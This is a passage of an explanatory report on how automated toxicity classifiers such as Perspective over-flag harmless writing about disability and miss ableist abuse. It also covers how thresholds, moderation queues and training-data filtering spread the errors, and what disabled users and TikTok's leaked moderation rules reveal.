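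This would also fit the results for other groups. After disability, Google's lowest pinned AUCs on both datasets were for Jewish and Muslim people, whom writers often mention in connection with religion. The auditors were puzzled that Google flagged a great deal of harmless text about Muslims, but hardly changed its scores when "Muslim" was replaced with "Christian". The same explanation would account for this, because both words concern religion and would both score high on "religion and belief".

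However, the auditors got similar results in the pilot with several choices of categories, which is evidence against this explanation, although they could not rule out a mistake of their own. Sites that use Google's service can choose which categories to act on, and a site that ignores "health" may see far fewer false positives than the auditors did.

### Hateful comments that the tools missed

Both the pilot and the 2025 audit conclude that most tools often miss hate against disabled people. Neither gives the rate for each tool, and the pilot's list of seven groups omits disability, though its results mention it. The conclusion is plausible because the tools missed a lot of hate in general. On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged more than any other but still missed over a third of the hateful sentences.

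A tool can rank comments well and still miss most of the hateful ones, so this result is compatible with the good pinned AUCs for disability. Perspective had an AUC of 83 percent for all of ToxiGen but missed 75.4 percent of the hateful sentences. It usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, but most hateful sentences fell below the auditors' threshold, which was apparently 0.5. A site could catch more of them by choosing a lower threshold, but it would usually flag more harmless comments too.

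In the sample that the auditors reread, 19 to 28 percent of each tool's misses occurred because the hate was implied. Another 8 to 15 percent involved an unusual name for the group, which the tool apparently did not recognize. A comment that calls disabled people "the blue badge brigade", after the British parking permit, might escape detection this way.

### How one habit leads to both errors

Over-flagging and under-flagging can both happen when a classifier relies too much on the words that name a group. It may have learned this from training data in which those words mostly appear in abuse. In HateXplain, for example, 85 percent of the sentences containing the neutral group words that the auditors looked for were labeled hateful.

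A simplified classifier might start every comment at a toxicity score of 0.10, add 0.35 for the word "disabled" and subtract 0.05 for a positive word such as "lucky". Real classifiers combine words in more complicated ways.

| Invented comment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| My disabled sister starts college today. | 0.10 + 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Lucky him, free parking and nobody expects him to work. | 0.10 − 0.05 | 0.05 |

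The first comment is harmless and the second mocks a disabled man, but the classifier gives the first a higher toxicity score, so no threshold would flag only the second. At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier flags the first and misses the second. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would clear the first but still miss the second, and lowering it enough to flag the second would flag almost everything.

The 2025 audit found signs of this pattern in the commercial tools. Its word-masking test picked out "disabled" and "mentally" in wrongly flagged sentences, along with many other group names. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 named a social group. The auditors also ran the test on hateful sentences that the tools had missed, which often contained words that lowered the score, such as "lucky", "brave", "health" and "respect".

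"Brave" and "health" come up often when people talk about disability. "How brave of her to go out looking like that" is an insult, but a classifier that treats "brave" as a sign of kindness may let it pass. The audit does not show how often this happened with comments about disability, because the word lists cover all the groups together.

The audit's substitution test also cannot establish how often commercial tools misjudge comments about disability, because only 31 of its 9,190 sentence pairs from HateXplain concerned disability, compared with 4,140 about Muslims. The auditors analyzed the hateful pairs separately from the harmless ones, which split the 31 into about 14 and 17.

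### High scores that lead to no flags

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at over-flagging. They wanted to know whether moderation tools would keep stories about certain groups from being written with AI. Their measure compares a group's false positive rate with the rate for the whole dataset:

speech suppression = false positive rate for the group / false positive rate for all texts.

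A value of 2 means that the tool flags harmless texts about the group twice as often as harmless texts in general. For tools that return scores, the median for harmless texts about the group was divided by the median for all harmless texts, using each text's highest score in any category.

One of their seven datasets consists of Jigsaw's templates and includes 4,542 sentences about disability, 1,514 for each of the terms "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed". Because the other groups' terms appear in the same templates, the comparison works much like a substitution test.

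| Tool | What the measure compares | Speech suppression for disability |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Scores | 2.92 |
| OpenAI | Scores | 1.80 |
| Google | Scores | 1.65 |
| Claude, with a moderation prompt from Anthropic | Flags | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard, a language model trained for moderation | Flags | 0.16 |
| OpenAI | Flags | 0.0 |

OpenAI's service appears twice because it returns both scores and verdicts. Its median score for harmless sentences about disability was nearly twice the overall median, but it flagged virtually none of them because the higher scores were still below the threshold. OpenAI had trained the service on similar templates, which may be why it did well, and it might do worse on real comments.

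Perspective's value for disability is 2.92, its second highest for any group after 3.6 for LGBT people. Its value for men is 0.46. Both are relative to the same overall median, so the median harmless sentence about disability scored about six times as high as the median harmless sentence about men. But this ratio doesn't show how high the scores were. A sixfold difference could be between 0.02 and 0.12, which would affect hardly any comments, or between 0.10 and 0.60, which would affect many.

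Proebsting and colleagues also analyzed all their data together, over half a million texts including online comments and plots of films and television episodes. They used regression to estimate the effect of a connection with disability while holding other factors constant, such as the length of the text and the other groups it mentions. Among harmless texts, a connection with disability raised Google's score by 0.16 and Perspective's by 0.08. It raised the odds that Claude would wrongly flag a text by about 6 percent, but lowered those odds by 14 percent for OpenAI and 16 percent for Llama Guard. The general finding that these tools suppress speech about social groups is therefore only partly true of disability.

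OpenAI, Google and Llama Guard were more likely to associate a text with self-harm if it was about disability, and Google often put film and television plots about disability in its "health" category. Some of these labels may be accurate, since the texts about disability include plots of films about mental disorders, some of which may well involve suicide. But a site that blocks everything in a self-harm category could also block someone's description of recovering from depression.

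A newer study, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), compares more systems but adds little about disability. It tested seven systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and four general-purpose language models, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often rated the same sentence very differently. According to a summary by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, the groups included disabled people, and the systems agreed most on race, gender and sexual orientation and least on education, interests and class. The summary does not include disability in either list.

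### Does the 2019 finding still describe Perspective?

The best-known evidence about disability terms is from 2019, when Perspective gave "I am a deaf person" a score of 0.44. In 2024, it flagged only 1.2 percent of all harmless ToxiGen sentences, or about 47 of 3,900. Even if all 47 were about disability, they would be about 11 percent of the 441 harmless sentences about it, assuming those come from the same sample. Perspective should have flagged many more if it still gave most harmless sentences about disability scores as high as in the 2019 example.

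Perspective's false positive rate was 3.3 percent on Civil Comments, but 21.8 percent on SBIC and 42.3 percent on HateXplain. The audit gives no separate rate for disability in any of these datasets, so a problem with comments about disability could easily have gone unnoticed.

The results of Proebsting and colleagues suggest that part of the 2019 effect remained. Sentences with "blind", "deaf" or "paralyzed" still scored well above the same templates about most other groups. This is compatible with the low false positive rate on ToxiGen, because a score can triple and still be far below 0.5. Perspective probably still reacted to disability terms around 2024, but the 2019 scores no longer show how strongly.

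Perspective's scores have changed over time, according to a test described in a 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues. Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of the tool to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The number labeled toxic fell by 49 percent, so it must have been about 20,000 originally. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a public ranking of how toxic their output was.

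Anyone comparing old scores with new ones might have concluded that the texts had become politer. Users could not prevent this by choosing a fixed version of the tool, and Jigsaw published no full list of changes. It announced updates in an online group but said it could not cover all of them there. Hartmann and colleagues object that researchers could not tell which version had produced a score. They accept that a toxicity classifier needs retraining, since slurs and coded insults change.

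Disability terms can still raise a comment's score even if scores have fallen overall. If every score halved, "I am a deaf person" would drop from 0.44 to 0.22 and "I am a tall person" from 0.03 to 0.015. Far fewer sites would flag the first sentence, but it would still score about fifteen times as high as the second.

Researchers will soon be unable to test Perspective on new sentences. Hartmann and colleagues published an archive of 5.9 million scores covering 77 datasets. It includes details of the queries and a code for each text, but researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets. With both the texts and the scores, they can check whether harmless comments about disability scored higher than other harmless comments. They can measure how much a disability term changes a score only if a dataset already contains sentences that are identical except for that term.

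Repeating the original test with 56 phrases would require 57,000 queries, including one for each of the 1,000 unaltered sentences. At Perspective's standard limit of one query per second, this would take about 16 hours. The test would have to be run before Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

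## How a raised score can hide or delay a comment

A toxicity score affects a comment only when a site acts on it. Some sites delete or hide comments with high scores, while others only ask a moderator to check them or ask the writer to reconsider. A disabled writer's comment with a raised score can therefore be deleted or hidden on one site and published as usual on another.

### Which comments cross the threshold

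Suppose a site acts on every comment that scores above a threshold *t*, and a disability term adds *d* to the score. The term changes the outcome only for comments that would otherwise score between *t* − *d* and *t*. With a threshold of 0.7 and a shift of 0.1, those are the comments between 0.6 and 0.7. Lower-scoring comments stay below the threshold even with the term, and the site would act on higher-scoring ones without it.

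Jigsaw said in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* (from about the end of 2021) that most sites using Perspective, including the New York Times, set their thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62 in 2019, so it would have passed even at 0.7. A comment that already scores fairly high for other reasons is more likely to cross the threshold. If a complaint about a landlord would score 0.25, and mentioning the writer's mental illness added the same 0.54 as in the short sentence, the total would be 0.79. The increase would probably be smaller in a longer comment.

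The number of comments that cross the threshold also depends on how many were close to it. If *G*(*s*) is the share of comments that would score *s* or less without the disability term, then

share that crosses = *G*(*t*) − *G*(*t* − *d*).

The next table shows two invented forums, each with 10,000 harmless comments about disability. It sorts the comments by the score they would get if a neutral phrase replaced the disability term.

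| Score without the disability term | Calm forum | Heated forum |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0 | 800 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0 | 700 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0 | 600 |
| Above 0.7 | 0 | 400 |

Suppose the disability terms raise the scores by 0.01 on average, slightly more than the 0.007 that Hutchinson and colleagues measured for recommended phrases. The number of comments that cross a threshold of 0.7 depends on how the increases are distributed. The figures assume that scores are spread evenly within each band and that the large increases affect comments at random.

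| Effect of the disability terms | Calm forum | Heated forum |
|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.01 | 0 | 60 |
| One score in 50 rises by 0.5 and the rest stay the same | 10 | 92 |

A small rise in every score makes no difference in the calm forum, because no comment there scores near 0.7. A few large rises cause more comments to be flagged in both forums, because they can push low-scoring comments, which are much more numerous, to 0.7. If the other 49 out of every 50 scores fell by about 0.01, the average shift would be zero, but the calm forum would still flag ten harmless comments.

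### Automatic removal

In its documentation, which ModsysML reproduces, Jigsaw lists fully automated moderation among the uses to avoid and tells sites to have people catch and correct mistakes. A site with only a few moderators might publish comments with toxicity scores below 0.9 and hold the rest for review.

Comment software can still make full automation easy. *Auto-moderation (toxicity & spam)*, a help page from the comment-section vendor Vuukle, says site owners can set the score at which the software queues a comment or rejects it. Coral's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to comments above the threshold. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments* says the software rejects them, but another Coral Project page says it hides them until a moderator decides. Rejection would keep a harmless comment about disability from appearing at all, while hiding it for review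 would delay it.

Facebook's system for comments that incite violence is one example of automatic removal. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million comments and posts from the summer of 2022. When a comment's score crossed the higher of two thresholds, Facebook deleted it at once and warned the writer. Other users saw no sign that the comment had existed. Writers who had recently broken the rules once also could not post for a day.

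The study compared comments just above the threshold with comments just below it. After Facebook deleted their comments, users posted less at first but gradually returned to their earlier rate. They also broke the rules less often, which is the intended benefit of automatic removal. The study did not cover disability, and writers whose comments were harmless might react differently.

Mistakes also add up for people who write about disability often. If each harmless comment had a 1 percent chance of being wrongly removed, and the mistakes were independent, someone who posted 100 such comments would have a 63 percent chance of losing at least one. A site that punishes repeated violations could suspend that person even if they had never been rude.

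### Human review

Jigsaw's documentation also describes a large publisher whose moderators read every comment but spend more time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. All three "I am a ..." sentences about disability scored in that range in 2019, while "I am a tall person" scored far below it. Closer review doesn't necessarily harm the writer, and it lets a moderator correct the classifier. But it takes time and gives the moderator more opportunity to find something to object to.

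The New York Times has used scores mainly to decide which comments need less attention. Its *Have a Comment?* (2017) describes a "summary score" based on a comment's potential for obscenity, its toxicity and its likelihood of rejection. Moderators could check comments scoring near 20 percent and, if those were acceptable, approve all comments scoring from 0 to 20 percent together. The Times also planned to approve the safest comments automatically. In 2017, Digital Trends reported that the system was approving around 20 percent of comments.

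Small shifts matter more with this kind of approval because its threshold is at the end of the scale where many comments score. In the calm forum, a rise of 0.01 in every score would push no comments above 0.7 but 150 above 0.2. Those 150 comments would not necessarily be rejected, but they would have to wait for someone to read them. The newspaper's summary score combines several measures, so the 2019 toxicity scores don't show which comments about disability would have missed the fast approval.

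According to The New York Times' *The Comments Section*, no comment appears before approval, approval is slower in the evenings and at weekends, and the newspaper regularly closes comments on older articles. A reader's comment about her guide dog, submitted on a Friday night, might appear after most people have stopped reading the discussion.

The scores also helped the New York Times open more articles to comments. CNN (2017) reported that the share of articles open to comments would rise to about 25 percent in June 2017. By May 2018, every top story on the homepage had a comment section, according to Adams (2018) in *New York Times*, a post on Google's blog. This gave disabled readers more places to comment, even if some of their comments took longer to appear.

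Rajadesingan (2026) found in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* that the increase in comment sections was larger for soft news, such as fashion and theater, than for contentious social issues. The study could not show whether the system rejected more comments about disability, because only published comments were available. The newspaper could check by comparing its moderators' decisions on harmless comments with and without disability terms.

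Discourse, a company that makes forum software, offers a plugin that checks posts after publication. The company's page *Google Perspective API* suggests a threshold of 0.9 for alerting moderators, but a post that reaches this score may not be abusive. According to the same page, the standard toxicity model with the default settings would flag a friendly message that contains a swear word.

The plugin can also scan private messages, and if it flags one, moderators and administrators receive the text. On a forum with this setting, a raised score could expose a private conversation about someone's mental illness, even if nothing is removed.

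### The order of the queue

When moderators have more comments than they can read at once, a raised score affects how long a comment waits. Hutchinson and colleagues ask whether moderators start with the highest or lowest scores, because that order determines which writers face delays.

On a site that reviews comments before publishing them, starting with the lowest scores puts comments about disability further back in the queue. If a moderator reads 100 comments an hour, the 50th comment appears after half an hour and the 450th after four and a half hours. If the moderator starts with the highest scores instead, a harmless comment containing a disability term appears sooner than it would have without the term. On a site that publishes first and reviews later, starting with the highest scores gives comments about disability more scrutiny, while similar comments about other subjects may get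 none.

A third option is to start with the comments that the classifier is least sure about. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this at Jigsaw and Google. If *p* is the classifier's estimate that a comment is toxic, the comment's priority is

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*).

The result peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Treating the 2019 scores as such estimates gives "I am a deaf person" a priority of about 0.25 and "I am a tall person" a priority of 0.03.

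The researchers trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments and tested them on a million comments from news sites. A simulated moderator reviewed a limited share, and the classifier decided the rest. Results were consistently better when the moderator started with the comments the classifier was uncertain about, rather than those with the highest toxicity scores.

The method helps with comments about disability that get borderline scores, but not with those the classifier confidently misclassifies. A harmless comment that scores 0.95 has a priority of only 0.05, so the classifier would probably decide what happens to it without a moderator's review. The test also assumed that the moderator was always right.

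### Warnings to writers

When a comment scores high, Coral warns the writer before involving a moderator. It publishes the reworded comment if the new score is low enough, and otherwise hides it and sends it to a moderator. Rieder and Skop report that the Spanish newspaper El País also warned commenters before posting. Discourse suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for warnings, slightly lower than for alerting moderators.

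In *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities*, a Community Signal interview about Perspective, Jigsaw's product manager CJ Adams compares the warning to the reactions people get in a face-to-face conversation and says he prefers it to moderation after the fact. Coral's head, Andrew Losowsky, told Rieder and Skop that warnings also make the use of AI more transparent. Both points are fair when a comment is rude, but a deaf person who has written politely about being deaf learns only that the software flagged the comment as possibly toxic.

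The writer also has to guess what caused the warning. Perspective can score the sentences of a longer comment separately, but Rieder and Skop note that it does not explain which words raised the score. The writer might replace "my schizophrenia" with "my condition", or give up on the comment. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that such warnings could disproportionately invalidate the language choices of people writing about disabilities and cause offense. They present this harm as hypothetical.

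Warnings can change what people write. Rieder and Skop mention the online game League of Legends, where 92 percent of players changed their behavior after automated warnings about sexist or abusive remarks. If people who write harmless comments comply as readily, a site may lose many mentions of disability without deleting a comment. Its records would show only the revised comments, with acceptable scores.

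### Lower visibility

A site can also leave a comment online but show it to fewer people. In the Facebook system that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied, a comment that crossed only the lower threshold disappeared from the default view. Readers could still see it by changing the setting to show all comments. Jigsaw's Tune extension did something similar for individual readers.

Hiding a comment is milder than deleting it, but a mistake is harder to notice. The study describes warnings only for deleted comments, so the writer of a hidden one might see no replies and assume that nobody was interested. Hiding comments had no statistically significant effect on how much their writers posted afterwards. Readers may lose more than writers do. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that people who read or search a forum might see fewer mentions of disability, which could reduce public awareness of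 how common it is.

### Do moderators defer to the score?

Human review corrects a classifier's mistakes only if moderators overrule it. People sometimes accept a computer's suggestion too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Moderation software may encourage this by displaying the classifier's output next to the comment. Coral shows moderators the toxicity score, and Disqus' *Detect and Manage Toxic Content with the Toxicity Mod Filter* describes a feature that tags comments as toxic. A moderator who sees "0.85" beside a blunt comment about incontinence may read the comment less charitably than they would without the score.

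The available accounts suggest that many moderators are cautious about relying on the software. In interview studies that Rajadesingan reviews, moderators wanted to be able to override it and doubted its judgment on "gray area" comments that needed context. The Financial Times's moderators checked every decision by hand when they began using an AI tool, according to Talking Biz News' *How the FT is using AI for its comments section*. The New York Times ran its own experiment on bias in Perspective and told its moderators about the results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*.

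These accounts describe what moderators think and how newsrooms introduced the tools, but they don't show how moderators act on scores, especially when tired late in a long shift. To measure how much moderators defer to the scores, a site could show them the same harmless comments about disability with high, low or no scores and compare the rejection rates.

Moderators who decide on comments in bulk have to rely on the scores. At the New York Times, they see comments arranged by score, read a sample from different parts of the range, and decide whether to publish the rest. They may therefore decide on a comment without reading it, based on others with similar scores. If 2 percent of the comments in a range are harmless ones about disability, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them about two-thirds of the time. Even moderators who know that Perspective is biased can't correct its score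 for a comment they never see.

### Filtering the text that trains language models

Toxicity scores can also affect writing about disability even when no comment section has blocked it. Companies train large language models on large amounts of text, and some first use a classifier to remove text it rates as toxic. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective for this filtering. Google and DeepMind have reported using it this way.

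A filter can remove a harmless text from a model's training data for the same reason a comment section can hide one, but the writer gets no warning and has no moderator to appeal to. The model then has less of that kind of writing to learn from. Hartmann and colleagues add that if developers use Perspective again to grade the finished model, the grade won't show what the filter removed.

Jigsaw's documentation advises developers to filter only at high thresholds, such as 0.9 or 0.95, because lower ones make bias more likely. But *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), OpenDCAI's documentation for a data-filtering tool, gives a default that keeps only texts scoring 0.5 or less. That default would have removed the 2019 example sentence about mental illness.

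If 10,000 harmless texts had the same scores as the comments in the calm forum, and disability terms added 0.3 to each, a filter at 0.5 would remove 500 of them and one at 0.9 would remove none. Losing a random 5 percent of such texts might hardly affect a language model trained on the rest. But the filter at 0.5 would remove the texts that scored highest before the increase, which might include angry accounts of discrimination or jokes in which disabled people call themselves "crips".

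Hartmann and colleagues say that filtering with Perspective disproportionately removes African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves, but they do not mention disability. The raised scores for disability terms make a similar loss plausible, especially at low thresholds, but its size is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by filtering a large collection of text and comparing how often the filter removes harmless passages that do and don't contain disability terms.

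## What disabled users report, and what can be traced to classifiers

Many disabled people have told researchers that social media platforms removed their posts or hid them from other users. These reports show harm, but users can rarely tell whether the cause was a classifier, a human moderator or another user's complaint. None of the studies traces a removal to a toxicity score, and most of the reports concern TikTok videos, not text comments on the news sites and forums that used Perspective.

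In one case with a documented cause, TikTok's written rules in 2019 required human moderators to limit the reach of disabled people, and no toxicity classifier was involved.

### Who took part

*Disability Activism on Social Media* (2023) is based on interviews with 20 disabled activists in the US between June and December 2021. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2024) spent a year interviewing 60 visually impaired TikTok users for *I Got Flagged for Supposed Bullying* and analyzed the accounts of the 20 who had experienced moderation. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 disabled content creators in the US, Canada and Europe for *Vulnerable, Victimized, and Objectified* and interviewed 20 of them.

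These samples can't show how common wrongful removals are. All three teams recruited people who were open about their disability online, and many participants posted often to large audiences. They probably attract more abuse and moderation than people who comment occasionally. Lyu and colleagues added questions about moderation only after several participants raised the subject, so 20 out of 60 is not a reliable rate even for blind TikTok users.

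### Removed posts and failed appeals

One of the activists said TikTok took down a video for bullying and harassment after she suggested a Black disabled woman should play a film character. Another said members of a Reddit community searched for disabled creators and reported their accounts until TikTok banned them. If so, hostile users may have caused some removals that look like a classifier's mistakes.

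Fifteen of the 20 blind TikTok users described moderation that Lyu and colleagues attribute to bias by TikTok or to conflicts with sighted users. Trolls pretended to be curious and asked mocking questions, such as how blind people clean themselves after using the toilet. Some blind users answered harshly, and TikTok then removed their videos but took no action against the trolls. TikTok removed one woman's video reply to someone who had harassed her about her disability, calling it bullying, and rejected her appeal.

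A text classifier could easily produce this pattern, because it detects rude words better than insults phrased as questions. But some of the replies were rude, so a classifier that flagged them would have been correct. The unfairness comes from judging a reply without the comment that provoked it, which a human moderator who sees only the reply can also do.

Other removals were about the video image, not text. One blind user often sat with their face at the top edge of the picture, and TikTok flagged a video of them in a strapless dress as apparently showing a naked minor. An app that told users how they appeared in the frame could have prevented this.

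The clearest sign of software reacting to words comes from a woman who posted a video about her father's abuse and quoted him. TikTok removed it for hate speech "in a split second", before anyone could have reported it, but left the same video up when she posted it without captions. This resembles a substitution test, since she changed only the captions and got a different result. However, the likely trigger was her father's abusive language, not a disability term, and the software may have used a list of banned words instead of a score. A friend with a hearing impairment could no longer follow her videos without captions, so she had to explain them in private messages.

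Fifteen of the 20 contacted TikTok about its decisions. Some got their videos back, but many were dissatisfied. One woman wrote out her objections and received only an automatic email. She also had to open several links to find out what she had supposedly done wrong, which she thought would be difficult for someone relying on a screen reader.

An appeal can fail even when the mistake is easy to prove. A woman with dwarfism told Heung and colleagues that harassers had joined her livestream, called her slurs and reported her as underage. TikTok stopped her from livestreaming for almost two years, even though she submitted her ID several times. It restored her access only after a relative contacted an employee. *Online microaggressions strongly impact disabled users* (2022), Cornell University's summary of an earlier study by Heung's team, mentions a woman with dwarfism whose posts kept disappearing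 because a platform took her for a minor. The two women could be the same person.

### Suspected loss of reach

Users can see when a post is gone, but they have more difficulty recognizing a shadowban, in which a platform leaves a post online but shows it to fewer people without telling the writer. An activist with 44,000 followers said some of her videos got only 300 views, and that these were always about disability or chronic illness. Another believed that algorithms sometimes suppress disability topics but added, "I don't have any proof".

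Views can fall for reasons other than suppression. One activist expected to lose followers if they talked openly about psychosis, which could lower views in much the same way. Another blamed a sudden fall in likes on having turned off comments under a video. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know how many people the platform showed each video to and how many of them watched it.

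Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook have denied that they shadowban or distanced themselves from the practice, according to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*, a report on research with marginalized users. Instagram has since tried to be more open by updating Account Status in 2023, a tool that is supposed to show users whether it has restricted them. LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) reports that creators in a more recent study called the tool "performative transparency".

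### Coded spelling, self-censorship and leaving

Some users disguise words they think will trigger moderation. One activist interviewed for *Disability Activism on Social Media* writes "d1s@bility" in her captions. A blind TikTok user who wanted to warn viewers that bullying can lead to suicide said "unlife" instead of "kill". Neither could know whether the disguise worked. Newer classifiers are better at recognizing odd spellings, so disguising words may make little difference on some platforms.

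Coded spelling also makes posts harder to read for some of the people they are meant for. Enhance the UK, a disability charity that posts about sex and relationships, says it has resorted to spellings such as "k!nk" and "bre@sts". It points out that these can cause problems for people who use screen readers or have dyslexia.

Others avoid certain subjects. One blind TikTok user keeps her videos neutral and no longer answers rude comments, because an offended viewer might report her and get a video banned. Among the creators in the 2024 study, however, self-censorship was mostly a response to abuse. One avoided discussing cochlear implants, a controversial subject among deaf people. Some gamers refused to review how accessible popular games were, because they expected attacks from fans. A more accurate classifier might reassure someone who fears wrongful removal, but it would help these gamers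 only if it also caught the attacks.

One blind user set up a second TikTok account in case the first was banned, so that disabled friends could still find them. An activist and the disability organization she worked with left TikTok because they considered it discriminatory. Their departure meant TikTok's users saw less about disability.

### TikTok's rules for disabled users

In late 2019, the German news site Netzpolitik.org published details of TikTok's moderation rules in Köver and Reuter's *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*. The two drew on leaked documents and hours of conversation with a source at TikTok whose identity and employment contract they had checked.

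One section of the rules concerned people whom TikTok considered "highly vulnerable to cyberbullying" because of their physical or mental condition. The company treated every video of such a person as a risk, whatever it was about, and limited its audience in two ways:

- **"Risk 4"** made a video visible only in the country where the user had uploaded it. Moderators had to apply this label to people with disabilities. A video from Germany could then reach at most 5.5 million people, instead of about a billion worldwide.
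- **"Auto R"** was for users whom TikTok considered particularly vulnerable. Once their videos passed a certain number of views, TikTok stopped recommending them in the For You feed, which users see when they open the app. The examples in the rules included facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome.

Moderators had about half a minute on average to decide whether a person in a video had such a condition. The source said moderators found some of the rules confusing. A 15-second clip is probably too short for anyone to recognize autism.

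TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" and automatically capped the reach of their videos. Some of them used the hashtag #disability or had the word "Autist" in their profiles. Others were fat, and many displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary. One user on the list was Annika, a 21-year-old kindergarten worker who posted dance videos. She learned about the list from the journalists and said she had never needed this protection.

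According to the source, staff repeatedly objected to the policy, but decision-makers in China dismissed their concerns. Constantin Grosch of the German disability organization AbilityWatch argued that measures against bullying should restrict bullies rather than their victims.

A TikTok spokeswoman told Köver and Reuter that the company had introduced the rules early on to counter bullying, had never intended them as a long-term solution and had since replaced them. The documents show the rules were still in force in September 2019. TikTok did not say when the old rules had started or whether it had consulted disability organizations about the new ones. In a later statement, quoted in The Guardian's *TikTok admits censoring certain users' videos to stop bullying* (2019), it called the old rules "a blunt and temporary policy" and said the approach had been wrong.

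The documents and TikTok's admission show that the company deliberately limited disabled people's reach. Software enforced the limits, but people decided whom to limit, based on users' appearance or profiles. Users could not have distinguished this from a biased classifier, because either would have left them with low view counts and no explanation.

The activist with 44,000 followers later cited TikTok's admission as a reason she suspected suppression. Her suspicion was reasonable given the company's record, but the old rules don't show that TikTok was still limiting disabled people's reach at the time of her 2021 interview.

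### Tying a removal to a toxicity score

The next table lists some of the cases above with their possible causes.

| What happened on TikTok | Possible cause | Could a text score be responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| It flagged an adult in a strapless dress as a naked minor | Image analysis or a human moderator | Very unlikely |
| It stopped a woman with dwarfism from livestreaming | False reports about her age | Very unlikely |
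| It removed a video with captions quoting abuse | A word list or a text classifier | Yes, but probably because of the quoted abuse |
| It removed a video about casting a Black disabled woman | A text classifier, user reports or a human moderator | Possibly |
| It removed a blind woman's reply to a harasser | A text classifier, user reports or a human moderator | Possibly |
| A video about disability got 300 views | The recommendation system, viewers' interests or a deliberate limit | Possibly, but nothing points to it |
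| It limited the reach of people with Down syndrome | Written rules that moderators applied | No |

The video about casting is the closest example of the effect that the substitution tests measure, because it mentioned a disability and the activist described it as harmless. But she also mentioned race, and only TikTok knows why the video was removed.

To show that a disability term caused a removal, an investigator would need the platform's log for that comment, including the text, the score, the classifier version, the threshold and any decision by a moderator. The investigator could then replace the term with a neutral phrase and rescore the comment with the same version of the classifier. If the new score fell below the threshold, the disability term had put the original score over it. Sites that used Perspective can run this test only until the tool closes, and the current version may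 not give an old comment the score it originally received.

Appeal records are less precise but cover more cases. If a site restored 40 percent of appealed comments about disability but only 20 percent of other appealed comments, it would seem to be making more mistakes about disability. However, people who distrust the process may appeal only when the mistake is obvious, which would raise the share restored even if mistakes were equally common. One blind TikTok user avoided appeals, believing they drew attention to an account. A site could avoid this problem by having people reread a random sample of all removed comments, appealed or not.

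### Disclosure under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives users in the European Union a legal right to a "statement of reasons" whenever a company that hosts their content removes or restricts it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement describes the restriction, its grounds and the facts behind the decision. Online platforms such as social networks must also send their statements to a public database, which the EU opened in September 2023 (*The DSA Transparency Database*, 2023). Platforms also have to publish overall figures for removals, appeals and their use of automation.

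The database shows whether software detected the content and whether the decision was automated, which is more than most users in the interviews could find out. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which lists the information that platforms submit, has no field for a score, a threshold or the name of a classifier, though a platform could mention these in its free-text account of the facts.

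Disability is also hard to find in the data. Platforms can add keywords to a statement, and some keywords name a group, such as "Cyber harassment against women". But the keywords for illegal or harmful speech, as listed by the investment platform eToro (2025), are defamation, discrimination, hate speech and a general "other" category. A wrongly removed comment about deafness might therefore appear under "hate speech" with comments about religion or race.

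Researchers can search the free text for words such as "disability", but they would probably find mostly removals of suspected attacks on disabled people and miss statements that mention only "bullying". More importantly, the database does not contain the removed content, so a record of an automated removal for hate speech looks the same whether the comment was a slur or a disabled person's complaint about being called one. The European Commission refers researchers who need the content to a separate procedure for requesting data from platforms, under Article 40 of the Act. Statements also disappear from the search function after six months and from the downloadable files after 18 months.

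No published analysis of the database appears to focus on disability. A disability organization could ask its members for their removed comments and the statements of reasons they should have received. It could then identify harmless comments about disability that software had removed without human involvement, but it would still need the platform's logs to show that the disability term caused the removal.

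### Calls for more protection

Disabled users also complain that platforms remove too little. In the 2024 survey by Heung and colleagues, 48 of the 50 creators had experienced hate or harassment because of their disability, and 39 reported sexual harassment. Platforms rarely acted on the creators' reports. One woman reported someone for using "cripple" as an insult and was told that it broke no rules.

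Participants in the 2022 study suggested that platforms should automatically delete microaggressions, subtle slights such as "You're so inspiring". A classifier strict enough to do this would probably also remove many friendly comments, because the same words can be sincere praise.

But loosening a filter to protect harmless comments can also silence people by letting abuse through. One creator no longer wanted to livestream his games after a group of strangers mocked his disability. From survey answers, Heung and colleagues estimated that LGBTQ disabled creators had an 81 percent chance of facing ableist hate "often" or "always", compared with 34 percent for other disabled creators. The analysis included only 48 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

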